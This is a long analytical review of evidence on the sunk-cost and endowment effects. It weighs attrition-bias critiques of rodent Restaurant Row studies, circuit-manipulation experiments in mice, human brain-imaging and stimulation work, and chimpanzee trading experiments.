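Ott, Masset and colleagues (2022) argue in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents* that the main result has the same problem. They compare the task to queuing for coffee. An economist wants coffee more on some days than others, and she joins a long queue only when she wants it a lot.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose she is willing to wait at most 12 minutes on a third of days, 20 minutes on another third and 28 minutes on the rest. She joins a 15-minute queue on the 20-minute and 28-minute days, but a 25-minute queue only on the 28-minute days. When 10 minutes remain, there is an even chance that a change in her schedule cuts the time she is willing to wait by 12 minutes. If it does, she leaves on a 20-minute day, because she is now willing to wait only 8 more minutes, but stays on a 28-minute day, because she is still willing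 to wait 16.

She therefore abandons the 15-minute queue on a quarter of the days she joins it and never abandons the 25-minute queue. With 10 minutes to go, she is more likely to stay if she has waited 15 minutes than if she has waited 5, even though she never considers how long she has waited. This happens because the days on which she wanted coffee less have dropped out of the comparison. This is attrition bias, which also affected the mental-effort experiment of Bogdanov and colleagues.

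Ott and colleagues built a model of an animal in Restaurant Row that works in the same way. The animal has a willingness to wait, W, measured in seconds.

- On arrival, W₀ = h + noise, where h is the animal's usual threshold and the noise differs from visit to visit.
- The animal accepts an offer of O seconds if W₀ > O.
- While it waits, W drifts at random: Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ + new noise.
- It quits if Wₜ falls below the time remaining, O − t.

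They set h at 18 seconds, the standard deviation of the arrival noise at 5 seconds, and that of the drift each second at 3 seconds. The animal accepts a 15-second offer if the arrival noise is above −3 seconds, but it accepts a 25-second offer only if the noise is above 7 seconds, which means it must be unusually keen. The table shows the results, with approximate percentages in the last row.

| | 15-second offer | 25-second offer |
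|---|---|---|
| Time waited when 10 seconds remain | 5 s | 15 s |
| Share of offers accepted | 73% | 8% |
| Average W₀ when accepted | 20.3 s | 27.3 s |
| Chance of staying to the end, with 10 seconds left | 93% | 98% |

The model animal has no rule about sunk costs, but it shows the pattern that Sweis and colleagues reported.

The drift in W adds a second kind of attrition. Even if every visit began with the same W, visits in which W drifted down would end early, so those still going after 15 seconds would tend to be the ones in which it had drifted up. Ott and colleagues point out that removing the variation in W₀ therefore does not remove the pattern. We also can't assume that W stays constant during the wait, because an animal whose motivation never changed would never quit an offer it had accepted.

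In the model, W starts to drift only when the animal starts to wait, so time spent deciding in the offer zone has no effect. Ott and colleagues did not try to model how long animals take to decide, which they think depends on attention, motivation and the difficulty of the choice. They argue that the lack of an effect in the offer zone doesn't show that there is a sunk-cost effect in the wait zone.

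Other animal studies are open to the same objection. Watzek and Brosnan reported in 2020 that capuchin and rhesus monkeys following a moving target with a joystick were more likely to finish the longer they had already kept going. Ott and colleagues reply that one first needs to know why the monkeys finished some trials and gave up on other, identical ones. *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice* analyses lever presses for food by the number already made and the number still needed, but a mouse that has made many presses on one trial is probably hungrier, or keener for some other reason, than one that has made few.

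### The reply from Redish's team

Redish, Abram and colleagues (2022), in *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions*, agree that the model produces the pattern, but deny that attrition is the reason and that the model describes real animals well.

The sunk cost effect was concentrated in bad deals, where the time remaining was still above the subject's usual threshold for that reward, and it disappeared once the time remaining fell below that threshold. An animal with a threshold of 18 seconds should therefore show little or no effect with 10 seconds to go, which makes the standard example somewhat misleading. Redish and colleagues infer that quitting corrects a mistake. The subject has accepted an offer it would normally refuse, and the time already spent makes the mistake harder to correct.

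The difference between bad and good deals was very clear in two datasets from mice, one from rats and two from people tested online. It was not significant in the people Sweis and colleagues had tested in person (p = 0.27), possibly because that sample was smaller. The original human data therefore do not support this part of the reply.

The concentration of the sunk cost effect in bad deals is also poor evidence against attrition, because Redish and colleagues found the same pattern in their own simulations of the attrition model. Subjects nearly always complete good deals, so time already spent can do little to make them more likely to stay.

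Next they simulated an agent that accepts every offer. The pattern was at least as strong, although it should have weakened if it came from being choosy on arrival. They also ran the model with 36 combinations of the two noise settings and measured the attrition bias in each, meaning how much the average W₀ of the surviving visits rises with time spent. The apparent sunk-cost effect depended mainly on the drift, and its size had no linear relation to the size of the attrition bias.

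This argument addresses only half of the objection. An agent that enters a 25-second wait with a W of 18 will almost certainly quit at its first chance, because 18 is less than the 24 seconds that remain. Accepting every offer therefore only moves the selection from the entrance to the first second of the wait. The measure of attrition also uses only W₀, so it leaves out visits that end because W has drifted down. Ott and colleagues had named these departures as a separate source of the pattern, and they would explain why the effect depended mainly on the drift.

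The model's poor fit to individual animals is a better criticism. Mice and rats run many sessions, so Redish and colleagues could estimate each animal's arrival noise from how consistently it accepted and refused offers. They then tested whether the model could match both the animal's apparent sunk-cost sensitivity and its baseline, which is how its chance of staying at the start of a wait depended on the delay. The model's baseline was significantly wrong in all five comparisons, two with mice at different stages of training and three with separate groups of rats. Its sunk-cost sensitivity was significantly wrong in two, both with rats.

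The model is therefore too simple. However, Ott and colleagues call it a toy model and do not claim that it accounts for all of the animals' behaviour. Their objection requires only that motivation varies for reasons the experimenter cannot see and that less motivated animals drop out sooner. Both could hold even if the model describes the variation badly. To defend the original conclusion, one would need to show that the effect remains after accounting for changes in motivation, and the model's poor fit does not show this.

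### Does the quitting rule count time already spent?

The most important disagreement is about the rule for quitting. In the model, the quit threshold starts at the offered delay and falls by one second for each second waited, so the longer the animal waits, the further W has to fall before the animal quits. Redish and colleagues call this "the literal definition" of sensitivity to sunk costs, and in their view the model produces a sunk-cost effect because its makers built one in.

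They tested this by changing the threshold. The middle columns below show what the threshold would be with 10 seconds left.

| Quit threshold | 15-second offer | 25-second offer | Result of the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls with the countdown (original model) | 10 | 10 | Sunk-cost pattern |
| Stays at the offered delay | 15 | 25 | Weaker pattern |
| Rises by one second per second | 20 | 40 | Reversed pattern |

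The table suggests a different conclusion from theirs. In the original model, the threshold with 10 seconds left is 10, whether the animal has waited 5 seconds or 15. Once W and the time remaining are known, the time already waited does not help predict the animal's choice. The animal is therefore not sensitive to sunk costs under the strict definition, which holds the future constant.

The falling threshold increases commitment in the model as the reward gets closer, but not because of time already spent. Redish and colleagues themselves distinguish between these two effects. The threshold looks like a rule about time spent because, for any one offer, time spent and time remaining add up to the offered delay, so a rule that follows one also follows the other.

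Only the altered versions make the decision to continue depend on time spent, and in them time spent makes continuing less likely. With the same time remaining, an animal whose threshold stays at the offered delay needs a higher W to continue after waiting 15 seconds than after waiting 5. This counteracts the attrition, so we should expect the pattern to weaken, as it does. When the simulation also prevented W from rising, the pattern disappeared. Redish and colleagues argue that in the original model, the growing spread of W carries information about time spent. It does, but an observer could use that information only because the low values of W have dropped out, and the animal itself acts on its present W.

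Ott and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument here, because the main comparison in the 2018 study can't distinguish varying motivation from a reluctance to waste time already spent waiting. They have not shown that mice ignore sunk costs, since a mouse could have both.

### Attention and predictability

Redish and colleagues suspect that the effect is Pavlovian. In their view, the subject learns to associate the countdown with the reward, and this association adds motivation to stay. They describe this as a form of the endowment effect. But as with Dayan and colleagues' model, this would produce a sunk-cost effect only if the added motivation grew with each second of the countdown.

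If it does build up, people who pay less attention to the countdown should show less of an effect. Kazinka, MacDonald and Redish (2021) tested this partly by accident in *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay*. They ran Web-Surf online and worried that people would do something else while they waited, so in one version they added a yellow button that darkened every 7 to 10 seconds. People had two seconds to click it. The button was supposed to keep people's attention on the task, but it seems to have distracted them from the countdown.

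After removing likely bots and incomplete sessions, the researchers had 259 people in the original version and 280 in the version with the button. They also excluded 33 people who preferred longer waits. In the original version, when the same time remained, people who had already waited longer were more likely to stay. In the version with the button, time already spent made no difference. This difference between the versions was significant.

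The Pavlovian account predicts this, but attrition could explain it too. People with the button quit only 1.3% of the offers they had accepted, compared with 3.1% in the original version. When few visits drop out, time spent has little chance to matter. Ott and colleagues add that the button may have given people a different goal while they waited.

The human data also have a problem that researchers can avoid with animals. Each person does only one session, so researchers pool everyone's choices. Patient people accept more long offers and quit less, which makes them overrepresented among those who have already waited 15 seconds. Kazinka and colleagues also combined all four types of video in their main analysis. Someone who has waited 15 seconds of a 25-second offer is more likely to be waiting for her favourite type than someone who has waited 5 seconds of a 15-second offer. Both problems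 would produce an apparent sunk-cost effect even if each person's motivation never varied.

An experiment with rats raises similar doubts. In *Certainty and Uncertainty of the Future Changes Planning and Sunk Costs*, Duin, Aman and colleagues (2021) ran eight rats on two mazes a day, each with four feeders and no separate offer zone. In one maze, delays were random. In the other, each feeder kept the same delay all session, such as 4, 10, 16 and 36 seconds, so a rat could know the delays after one lap. The rats showed sunk-cost sensitivity in both mazes, but significantly less when the delays were predictable.

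Predictable delays may have weakened the sunk cost effect by helping the rats plan. But Redish and colleagues report that the rats' choices were also more consistent in the maze with predictable delays. In Ott and colleagues' model, more consistent choices mean less noise, which can also shrink the apparent effect.

The timing of the effect also fits both explanations. With random delays, rats slowed down at every feeder, and those that left did so after a few seconds. The apparent sunk-cost effect began only after about five seconds. With predictable delays, rats ran straight past the feeders they did not want, and the effect began immediately. Redish and colleagues conclude that time spent waiting starts to affect a rat's decision once the rat has committed itself. However, attrition predicts the same timing, because visits on which the rat is less motivated start to drop out when rats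 start to leave.

The researchers tried to find out whether the time a rat spends deciding later counts towards its sunk costs. They compared two versions of the model, which predicted curves that bend in opposite directions. The data from rats suggested that deciding time does not count, and the data from mice suggested that it does. But it is hard to conclude much from these results, because the curve for the rats explained only 13% of the variation, and fitted better than a straight line only after the researchers had removed an outlier.

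### An experiment with a closed door

Ott and colleagues propose changing the offer partway through the wait. At a random moment, the tone would change to signal a new, randomly chosen delay. The time remaining would then not depend on the delay the animal originally accepted, so a longer wait would no longer indicate a keener animal.

In their simulation of this, the pattern disappeared for an agent that ignores sunk costs and appeared for one whose W rises by an extra second for each second it waits. The design assumes that the new tone makes the animal reassess the offer from scratch. If some of its old motivation carries over, attrition before the change could still affect the result, because the animal can leave during that time.

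An experiment could remove this weakness by closing a door behind the animal. The animal would choose to enter the wait zone after a tone that gives no information about the delay. The door would then stay shut for 5 or 15 seconds, at random. When it opened, a tone would signal that 10 seconds remain. No animal could drop out early, and those held for 5 seconds would have been as keen when they entered as those held for 15.

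The rival accounts make different predictions about this experiment. With the settings of Ott and colleagues, and if the new tone does not reset W, the model animal would leave as soon as the door opened on about 17% of visits after a 5-second wait and 26% after a 15-second wait, because over the longer wait its motivation has had more time to drift and nothing has removed the low values. If the new tone does reset W, the two figures should be equal. For an animal whose W also rises by a second for each second waited, the figures would be about 6% and 3%, so only this animal would be more likely to stay because it had waited longer.

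Being shut in may not feel like an investment, so a null result would leave some doubt about waits the animal is free to end. It would help to run the same test in the offer zone, keeping the animal there for 5 or 15 seconds before it can accept or refuse. So far, the evidence that time in the offer zone doesn't count comes from animals and people who chose how long to hesitate, and they may hesitate longest over the offers they find least attractive. If a random delay in the wait zone made subjects more likely to stay, but a random delay in the offer zone did not, attrition could not explain the difference. The human version would be easy to run, since the experimenter would only have to disable the skip, accept and quit buttons for a few seconds.

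## Does changing instinct-related brain circuits change the two effects?

An experiment with a closed door could show whether waiting itself makes an animal more willing to stay, but to find out which part of the brain is responsible, researchers have to alter a circuit and see whether the effect changes. Redish and colleagues cite two such experiments when they link sunk costs to the instinctual system. Both concerned the nucleus accumbens shell and used optogenetics, in which a virus gives chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein so that researchers can activate them with light from an optical fibre in the brain.

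### Weakening a connection to the shell

The infralimbic cortex, near the front of a rodent's brain, sends signals to the shell. Rodents with an inactivated infralimbic cortex have trouble learning to stop seeking a reward that no longer comes, so it is reasonable to test whether this connection helps control quitting.

Sweis, Larson and colleagues (2018), in *Altering gain of the infralimbic-to-accumbens shell circuit*, weakened the connection from the infralimbic cortex to the accumbens shell in mice that knew the Restaurant Row task. Sweis's doctoral thesis, *Beyond Simple Tests of Value* (2018), describes the experiment in detail. After 70 days of training, the researchers split 30 male mice into three groups of ten. One group received ten minutes of light at 10 pulses per second, which weakens the connection for at least a day. Another received short bursts at 100 pulses per second,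 which don't change the connection's strength, as a control for the light and the handling. The third received no light. The first two groups later swapped treatments, then went back to their original ones for five evenings in a row. The mice always received the light four hours after the day's session, so it never disrupted their brain activity while they were choosing.

After the slow pulses, the mice gave up less readily. Their wait-zone threshold, the delay at which a mouse switches from mostly waiting to mostly quitting, rose in all three rounds. The rise was clearest after the five evenings and lasted for several days. The mice also quit a smaller share of the offers they had accepted, but their threshold for accepting offers did not change significantly. They ran as many laps, earned as much food and moved as fast as before, so changes in appetite or movement are unlikely to explain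 the results.

Sweis also measured the connection's strength in slices of each mouse's brain. Mice with stronger connections had lower wait-zone thresholds, with a correlation of −0.51. Without the slow-pulse group, the correlation was −0.50 for the wait zone and −0.33 for the offer zone. Only the wait-zone correlation was significant, but 20 mice are too few to show that the two correlations differ. So the evidence that the connection matters only after a mouse has accepted an offer comes mainly from the light treatment.

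The experiment shows that this connection affects quitting, but not that it affects sensitivity to sunk costs, because a higher threshold could be interpreted in two ways. The invented figures below give a mouse's chance of staying when 10 seconds remain.

| | Has waited 5 seconds | Has waited 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 80% | 90% |
| More patient in general | 88% | 98% |
| More sensitive to time spent | 80% | 98% |

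The threshold would rise in both treated cases, but time already spent would matter more than before only in the last row. Distinguishing the two cases requires comparing waits with the same time left but different times spent, and none of the analyses in Sweis's account of the experiment does this. Redish and colleagues nevertheless cite the experiment as evidence that sunk-cost sensitivity in mice depends on the shell.

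Sweis's mice could plausibly have become more patient. *Methylphenidate, but not citalopram, decreases impulsive choice in rats* reports that damage to the shell made rats more willing to wait for a larger reward. But if Sweis's mice had become more patient in general, they should also have accepted longer offers, and they did not.

Sweis interprets the change as a loss of self-control when mice re-evaluate a choice. He also reports that the mice quit less efficiently, because fewer of their quits were on offers longer than their threshold. But he took the threshold from the same session, and the treatment had raised it, so some offers no longer counted as too long. This could account for part of the drop in efficiency.

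### Stimulating four inputs to the shell

The second experiment did look at time already spent. In *A quadruple dissociation of reward-related behaviour in mice across excitatory inputs*, Lind, Sweis and colleagues (2023) used light to stimulate one of four inputs to the shell in each group of mice. Each mouse explored a square box with a distinctive zone in each corner, rather than running Restaurant Row, and earned no food. Entering the one active zone switched on the light for up to 5 seconds, followed by a 15-second pause. A mouse could wait out the pause for more stimulation, or leave and come back to get it sooner. The next day, the researchers moved the active zone to another corner. Twelve control mice had the same surgery and light, but their neurons lacked the light-sensitive protein.

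| Source of the input | Mice | Behaviour when it was stimulated |
|---|---|---|
| Medial prefrontal cortex (infralimbic area) | 7 | Left the active corner and re-entered it repeatedly |
| Ventral hippocampus | 7 | Spent more time in the active corner on both days |
| Basolateral amygdala | 11 | Showed a modest preference for the corner, and became more reluctant to leave as they waited |
| Paraventricular thalamus | 6 | Spent less time in the active corner, but did not avoid it entirely |

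Lind and colleagues calculated how likely a mouse was to stay during the pause, given how long it had already waited. This probability was significantly higher in the amygdala group than in the hippocampus group on both days. They propose that the amygdala input assigns value to time invested. That would add a bonus that grows as an animal waits, which the instinctual hypothesis does not include.

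However, every pause lasted 15 seconds, so the longer a mouse had waited, the less time it had left. Mice might therefore have become more reluctant to leave because the next stimulation was getting closer. The hippocampus group faced the same schedule, so the schedule alone doesn't explain the difference between the groups, but stimulating the amygdala input could simply make mice more responsive to a reward that is about to arrive. Attrition is also a problem, because the mice still in the corner after 12 seconds are the ones that had not felt like leaving earlier.

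The amygdala group also moved around less during the task, and an inactive mouse tends to stay where it is. Lind and colleagues argue against a general slowing, because stimulation that did not depend on the mouse's behaviour had no such effect. But only four of the mice they tested this way received stimulation of the amygdala group's pathway.

Redish and colleagues call this a conditioned place preference task, but the corner was still delivering stimulation during the preference test. In the usual version, the animal no longer receives any drug at that stage. They also use place preference as an analogy for the endowment effect. The hippocampus group had the most consistent place preference, while the amygdala group had a weaker preference and was more sensitive to time spent. If place preference really is the animal counterpart of the endowment effect, the two effects may depend on different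 inputs to the shell.

The two experiments also share a target, but their results don't fit together neatly. Sweis and his co-authors altered the infralimbic input, but in Lind and colleagues' experiment the amygdala input made mice sensitive to time spent. One experiment weakened a connection for days and the other briefly activated it, so the results don't contradict each other, but neither replicates the other. Both experiments come from the same group at the University of Minnesota, and both used only male mice. The sex of the mice could matter, because *Change-of-mind neuroeconomic decision-making is modulated by LINC00473 in medial prefrontal cortex* found that changing the expression of a gene in that region affected males and females differently.

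### Dopamine, quitting and hard work

Kocharian, Redish and Rothwell (2024) later used Restaurant Row to study the core of the accumbens, which is next to the shell. In *Individual differences in decision-making shape how mesolimbic dopamine regulates choice confidence*, they recorded and altered the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation and learning. They divided their mice into those that considered the delay when accepting offers and those that accepted long and short delays about equally often.

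Dopamine dipped just before a mouse quit, so the team tried to cause quitting by suppressing dopamine for up to four seconds at the start of a wait. They did this on half of the offers longer than 15 seconds for each mouse's two favourite flavours, and used the other half for comparison. The eight offer-sensitive mice quit more often (p = 0.048) and the other seven did not, but the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.098). The offer-sensitive mice did not quit more often when the researchers suppressed dopamine for all four flavours.

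When the team boosted dopamine while mice were considering long offers of their less-preferred flavours, the offer-sensitive mice were less likely to quit afterwards, even though the stimulation had ended before they began to wait. This time the difference between the groups was significant.

These results make it harder to treat quitting as a sign of instinct. Redish and colleagues include the accumbens core among the structures that deliberation depends on, and here a change in the core altered quitting in the mice that seemed to deliberate most. In the recordings, dopamine rebounded after a mouse quit. The rebound was larger when the abandoned offer had been poor, but it did not depend on how long the mouse had waited. A signal of time already spent could still exist in the shell, where the team did not record.

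Stanford researchers have linked dopamine to past effort more directly. The university's *The neuroscience behind the sunk cost effect* (2026) describes their 2023 experiment, in which mice had to poke their noses into a hole between one and nearly 50 times, or risk foot shocks, to get sugar water or direct stimulation of dopamine release. The more effort or risk of shocks it took to get a reward, the more dopamine the mice released when they received it. Neir Eshel, one of the researchers, said this may be "the neural basis for sunk cost".

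*Cholinergic modulation of dopamine release drives effortful behavior*, a follow-up study by Touponse, Pomrenze, Eshel and colleagues, reports that another chemical messenger, acetylcholine, produces the extra dopamine. When the researchers blocked acetylcholine's influence, mice worked less for rewards that required a lot of effort but still took rewards that required little.

This is causal evidence about effort, but not yet about sunk costs. The extra dopamine arrives with the reward, when the mouse no longer has to decide whether to carry on. The mouse could learn from it that rewards requiring more effort are worth pursuing, and so work harder next time. But a mouse that expects to make 50 pokes has more work ahead than one that expects to make a single poke, so its willingness to work does not show how pokes it has already made affect its decision to continue.

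### Human brains

Most of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. These studies can show that activity varies with a choice, but not that it causes the choice.

In *Neural Antecedents of the Endowment Effect* (2008), Knutson and colleagues scanned 24 people as they considered buying products, selling them, or choosing between a product and money. Across buying and selling combined, the nucleus accumbens was more active for products people preferred. Activity in the right insula while people considered selling products they liked predicted how strongly they showed the endowment effect. This region is often active when people expect something unpleasant. Knutson and colleagues concluded that ownership makes the possible loss of a good more salient, which is closer to loss aversion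 than to an added attraction to the good.

De Martino and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the same part of the brain in *The Neurobiology of Reference-Dependent Value Computation* (2009). Their participants bought and sold lottery tickets in a brain scanner and, as usual, asked more as sellers than they offered as buyers. Activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the accumbens, tracked how much people's prices changed between buying and selling. Activity in other regions tracked the tickets' expected value.

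The gap is associated with activity roughly where the instinctual account predicts, but an instinct that responds to things within reach is unlikely to respond to a lottery. Either the instinctual system also responds to abstract goods, which would undermine one of the hypothesis's more distinctive predictions, or the activity reflects some other process. Standard fMRI also has trouble separating the shell from the core, a distinction the hypothesis needs.

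Human studies link the sunk-cost effect to the prefrontal cortex. In *Sunk costs in the human brain* (2014), Haller and Schwabe scanned people as they made investment decisions. When people had already invested, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which helps to represent the value of options, contributed less to their decisions. The reduction was larger in people who showed a stronger sunk-cost effect. The researchers linked activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex to a wish not to be wasteful.

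Bogdanov, Ruff and Schwabe tested this second area in *Transcranial stimulation over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex increases the impact of past expenses on decision-making* (2017). They passed a weak electric current through the scalp above the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex while people did an investment task. The sunk-cost effect increased when the current ran in the direction that usually makes neurons more excitable. Neither current in the other direction nor a sham treatment changed the effect. The stimulation did not affect choices when people had made no earlier investment, so it did not just make them more willing to invest.

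The mouse experiment on the infralimbic connection needed a comparison like this last one, and the result fits poorly with the instinctual hypothesis. If instinct pulls people towards what they have paid for and deliberation restrains them, stimulating a region associated with planning and self-control should weaken the effect, but it strengthened it. That fits better with people following a rule against waste, which the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex may help them apply. However, the current spreads well beyond its target, and its effects vary between people. Investing money may also engage different processes from waiting for food, so the result is stronger evidence against an instinctual explanation of this task than against an instinctual explanation of the mice's behaviour.

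### From a region to a process

Inferring a process from activity in a brain region is risky because most regions take part in several processes. Suppose the accumbens is active in 80% of tasks that engage instinct and in 50% of tasks that don't. If you start out thinking a task is 50% likely to engage instinct, seeing activity there should raise your estimate only to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.25), or about 62%. These figures are invented, but activity that is common in both kinds of task is weak evidence of which kind you are looking at.

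Manipulating a brain region can show that it matters to a choice, but researchers still have to work out which of its functions changed. For the nucleus accumbens shell, there are several candidates. Marinescu, Kamal and colleagues (2026), in *The nucleus accumbens shell regulates hedonic feeding via a rostral hotspot*, connect it with eating for pleasure, and it also affects patience. There is good reason to associate it with Pavlovian learning too. According to *The influence of nucleus accumbens shell D1 and D2 neurons*, researchers think the shell combines what an animal has learned about cues with what it has learned about actions, so that a cue for a particular outcome can guide the choice between actions. The role in Pavlovian learning supports Redish and colleagues' decision to assign the shell to the instinctual system, but combining the two kinds of learning means that the shell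 also uses information about the consequences of actions, which instinct in their framework does not represent.

Results from the amygdala are no easier to interpret. *Optogenetic Dissection of Temporal Dynamics of Amygdala-Striatal Interplay during Risk/Reward Decision Making* (Bercovici, Princz-Lebel and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier studies in which the pathway from the amygdala to the accumbens biased rats towards larger, riskier rewards. The amygdala also matters to the main rival explanation, loss aversion. De Martino, Camerer and Adolphs reported in 2010 that two people with amygdala damage showed no loss aversion when they gambled for money. So if silencing the amygdala removed the sunk-cost effect, loss aversion could also explain the result.

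A more informative experiment would combine a circuit manipulation with the closed-door design, in which the experimenter decides how long the animal waits. Silencing the amygdala's input to the shell should reduce the difference between animals held for 5 seconds and animals held for 15, without changing what they do when they have not waited at all. That would rule out a general change in patience. Two further changes would help to separate the explanations:

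- **Make staying an action.** In Restaurant Row, a mouse that does nothing eventually gets its food, so it may stay because it has failed to reconsider. If the animal had to press one lever to stay and another to leave, it could not stay by default. Added instinctual value predicts that the effect of waiting, and its dependence on the circuit, would survive.
- **Hide the signals of food during the wait.** The animal loses the same amount of time whether or not it can see the feeder and hear the countdown. If silencing the circuit mattered only when those signals were present, that would favour an instinctual pull over an aversion to losing time. A defender of loss aversion could still reply that an animal without signals does not connect the time with the food, so this test is less decisive than the first.

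### The endowment effect

There is much less causal evidence about the endowment effect than about sunk costs. For sunk costs, researchers have changed quitting in mice by altering the shell's inputs and the core's dopamine, and have changed people's investment choices with an electric current. Only some of these experiments measured the effect of past costs. For the endowment effect, nobody appears to have altered a circuit in an animal and tested whether owning a good made the animal value it more. In people, Votinov and colleagues reported in 2013 that electrical stimulation through the scalp changed the size of the endowment effect. However, they targeted the right inferior frontal gyrus, which is part of the brain's outer surface and is not one of the regions that Redish and colleagues assign to instinct.

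Current applied to the scalp cannot reach the accumbens selectively, but some people with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder already have electrodes in or near it as a treatment. Researchers could ask them to price mugs with the stimulation on and off, as sellers and as choosers, with the mug in their hands or across the room. If an instinct adds value to whatever a person is holding, stimulation that alters this instinct should change prices by similar amounts for sellers and choosers when they are holding the mug, and have little effect when they are not. If the stimulation alters loss aversion, it should mainly change the sellers' prices, wherever the mug is. There would be few patients, and their condition might affect how they feel about possessions, so the most useful comparison would be each patient's prices with the stimulation on and off.

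## Could natural selection have favoured holding on to goods and investments?

If an inborn system makes people overvalue a mug they own, that system evolved. The tendency either helped our ancestors or was a by-product of a trait that helped them, and related species may share it.

### The risk of letting go

For most of human history, nobody had money, contracts or courts. Someone who handed over a piece of meat in the hope of getting a better one could end up with neither. Jones and Brosnan (2008), in *Law, Biology, and Property*, argue that natural selection could therefore have favoured a tendency to keep what one has. In a modern shop, where buyers can usually count on getting what they pay for, the same tendency stops people from making good trades. Jones calls this time-shifted rationality, meaning that behaviour that was useful in ancestral conditions leads to poor choices in present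 ones. Similarly, moths steered well by the moon and stars until people put up streetlamps.

Suppose an animal holds food worth 4 to it and could swap it for food worth 5. If the partner cheats with probability *d*, trading is worth (1 − *d*) × 5 on average, so the animal should trade only if *d* is below 20%. An animal that could judge *d* accurately would need no bias, because it could refuse only the risky trades. The case for a bias is stronger if the animal judges the risk badly and does better with a rule of thumb. Brosnan and Jones (2023), in *Using an evolutionary approach to improve predictive ability in the social sciences*, stress that the animal need not understand the risk, as long as it behaves as if it did.

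Jones and Brosnan drew three predictions from this. Other species, especially primates, should show the endowment effect. The effect should vary between goods. And it should be strongest for goods that have long mattered to survival and reproduction, so it should be stronger for food than for toys, and for objects than for abstract rights.

The third prediction does not follow from the risk of cheating alone. Losing food harms an animal more than losing a toy, but getting better food also benefits it more than getting a better toy. In the example, the cut-off is 20% whether the two items are worth 4 and 5 or 40 and 50. Reluctance should be stronger for food only under a further assumption. A plausible one is that losing a meal hurts a hungry animal much more than a slightly better meal helps it.

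### Chimpanzees with foods and toys

Brosnan, Jones and colleagues first tested these predictions in *Endowment Effects in Chimpanzees* (2007). They adapted Knetsch's exchange experiment for 33 adult chimpanzees in Texas. The foods had to last long enough to trade, so the researchers used a stick of frozen juice, and peanut butter inside a plastic pipe. On one day, a chimpanzee chose between the two foods. On each of two other days, it received one food and could swap it for the other a few seconds later. The researchers did the same with two toys, a rope and a rubber bone, and 31 of the chimpanzees completed those trials.

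| | Chose it over the other item | Kept it when offered the other item |
|---|---|---|
| Peanut butter | 58% | 79% |
| Frozen juice | 42% | 58% |
| Rubber bone | 74% | 16% |
| Rope | 26% | 10% |

Fourteen chimpanzees kept both foods and only two traded both. If each animal had chosen at random in line with the group's preferences, about eight would have kept both and about eight would have traded both. Inconsistent tastes are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

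Distrust of the experimenter does not explain the effect well either. When the researchers later offered a banana for the juice stick, 26 of 29 chimpanzees traded at the first opportunity and the other three at the second. This also suggests the effect was modest, since having the juice stopped many chimpanzees from trading it for something slightly better but stopped almost none from doing so for something much better.

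The results for toys are harder to interpret. Most of the chimpanzees traded both toys away, and about 80% would swap a toy for an identical one, so they apparently enjoyed trading with the experimenter more than they cared about the toys. A chimpanzee that was slightly attached to its rope would have traded it anyway. Vanderbilt Law School's *Charting the Evolutionary Roots of Cognitive Biases* describes the effect as 14 times more likely for foods than for toys, but that ratio compares 42% of the chimpanzees with 3%, which is a single animal.

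### Tools with and without food

Jones, Brosnan and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution and the Expression of Biases*, changed how useful the same objects were to avoid comparing different objects. They gave 20 chimpanzees a paper sponge, which could soak up juice, or a stick, which could reach oatmeal in a container. Neither tool worked for the other food. The figures show how many chimpanzees kept a tool when they could swap it for the other.

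| | No food present | Food visible but out of reach | Food within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the stick | 2.5% | 0% | 45% |
| Kept the sponge | 27.5% | 20% | 85% |

When the food was within reach, every chimpanzee that could choose freely took the sponge, but almost half of those that started with the stick kept it. About a third kept both tools, though none did so when they could not get the food. Jones and colleagues conclude that the endowment effect depends on how useful an object is at the time, as one would expect if it evolved to protect valuable things from risky trades.

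Another explanation is that the chimpanzees were impatient. A chimpanzee with a stick could start eating oatmeal immediately, while one that swapped the stick for the sponge had to wait a few seconds for juice. The animals always either traded or used the tool within seconds, so keeping the stick meant starting to eat. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could lock both containers for half a minute after handing over the tool. Trading would then not delay the food or juice, and a chimpanzee that still kept the stick would show attachment to it.

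An experiment in Leipzig came close to this test. *The Limits of Endowment Effects in Great Apes* (Kanngiesser, Santos and colleagues, 2011) reports tests on bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans. The apes showed a clear endowment effect with food. Only 18% of 22 apes chose a slice of banana over a food pellet, but 64% kept the banana if they started with it. In a second experiment, 23 apes received one of two sticks, either of which could reach half a grape. The experimenters put out the grape only after a 15-second trading period, because apes in a pilot had ignored them once food was available. 70% of the apes traded both sticks, and most even traded a working stick for one too short to reach the grape.

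The sticks were about to be useful, and the apes had learned what they were for. If usefulness produced the effect, the apes should have held on to the sticks. The Texas and Leipzig results fit together better if the effect depends on whether food is available right now.

Kanngiesser and colleagues suggest that apes may simply find it hard not to eat food they are holding. At the start of the food experiment, all the apes would trade a piece of carrot for the banana or the pellet. By the end, only about 60% would, even though the carrot was the less attractive food. But Jones and Brosnan had already noted in 2008 that chimpanzees can resist food within reach for at least two minutes, much longer than the Texas food trials required. The chimpanzees that traded frozen juice for a banana could evidently resist eating what they held too. So apes can resist the urge to eat, but it might still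 be strong enough to stop them from trading for a small gain.

An urge to eat food within reach is a good example of what Redish and colleagues mean by an instinctual system, and it could make an animal keep its food even if it had no sense of owning anything. The ape experiments are therefore stronger evidence for an inborn pull towards food in the hand than for an inborn attachment to possessions. An urge to eat would not explain why people also hold on to mugs and pens.

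### A score for evolutionary importance

In 2020 Jaeger, Brosnan, Levin and Jones tested the third prediction on people. As Brosnan and Jones describe it, one group of online participants rated 24 items from 1 to 9 on six factors: health, attractiveness to dates, social status, basic needs, value and tangibility. The items ranged from free lifetime access to the best healthcare to half a pound of styrofoam packing peanuts. A second group imagined owning each item and named the lowest price they would accept for it, while a third imagined not owning it and named the highest price they would pay. The researchers used the first group's ratings to score each item's evolutionary importance, and the scores predicted 52% of the variation in the size of the endowment effect. According to *New research on 'endowment effect' points to evolutionary roots of cognitive biases* (2020), this was the first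 study to predict such differences across a large set of new items.

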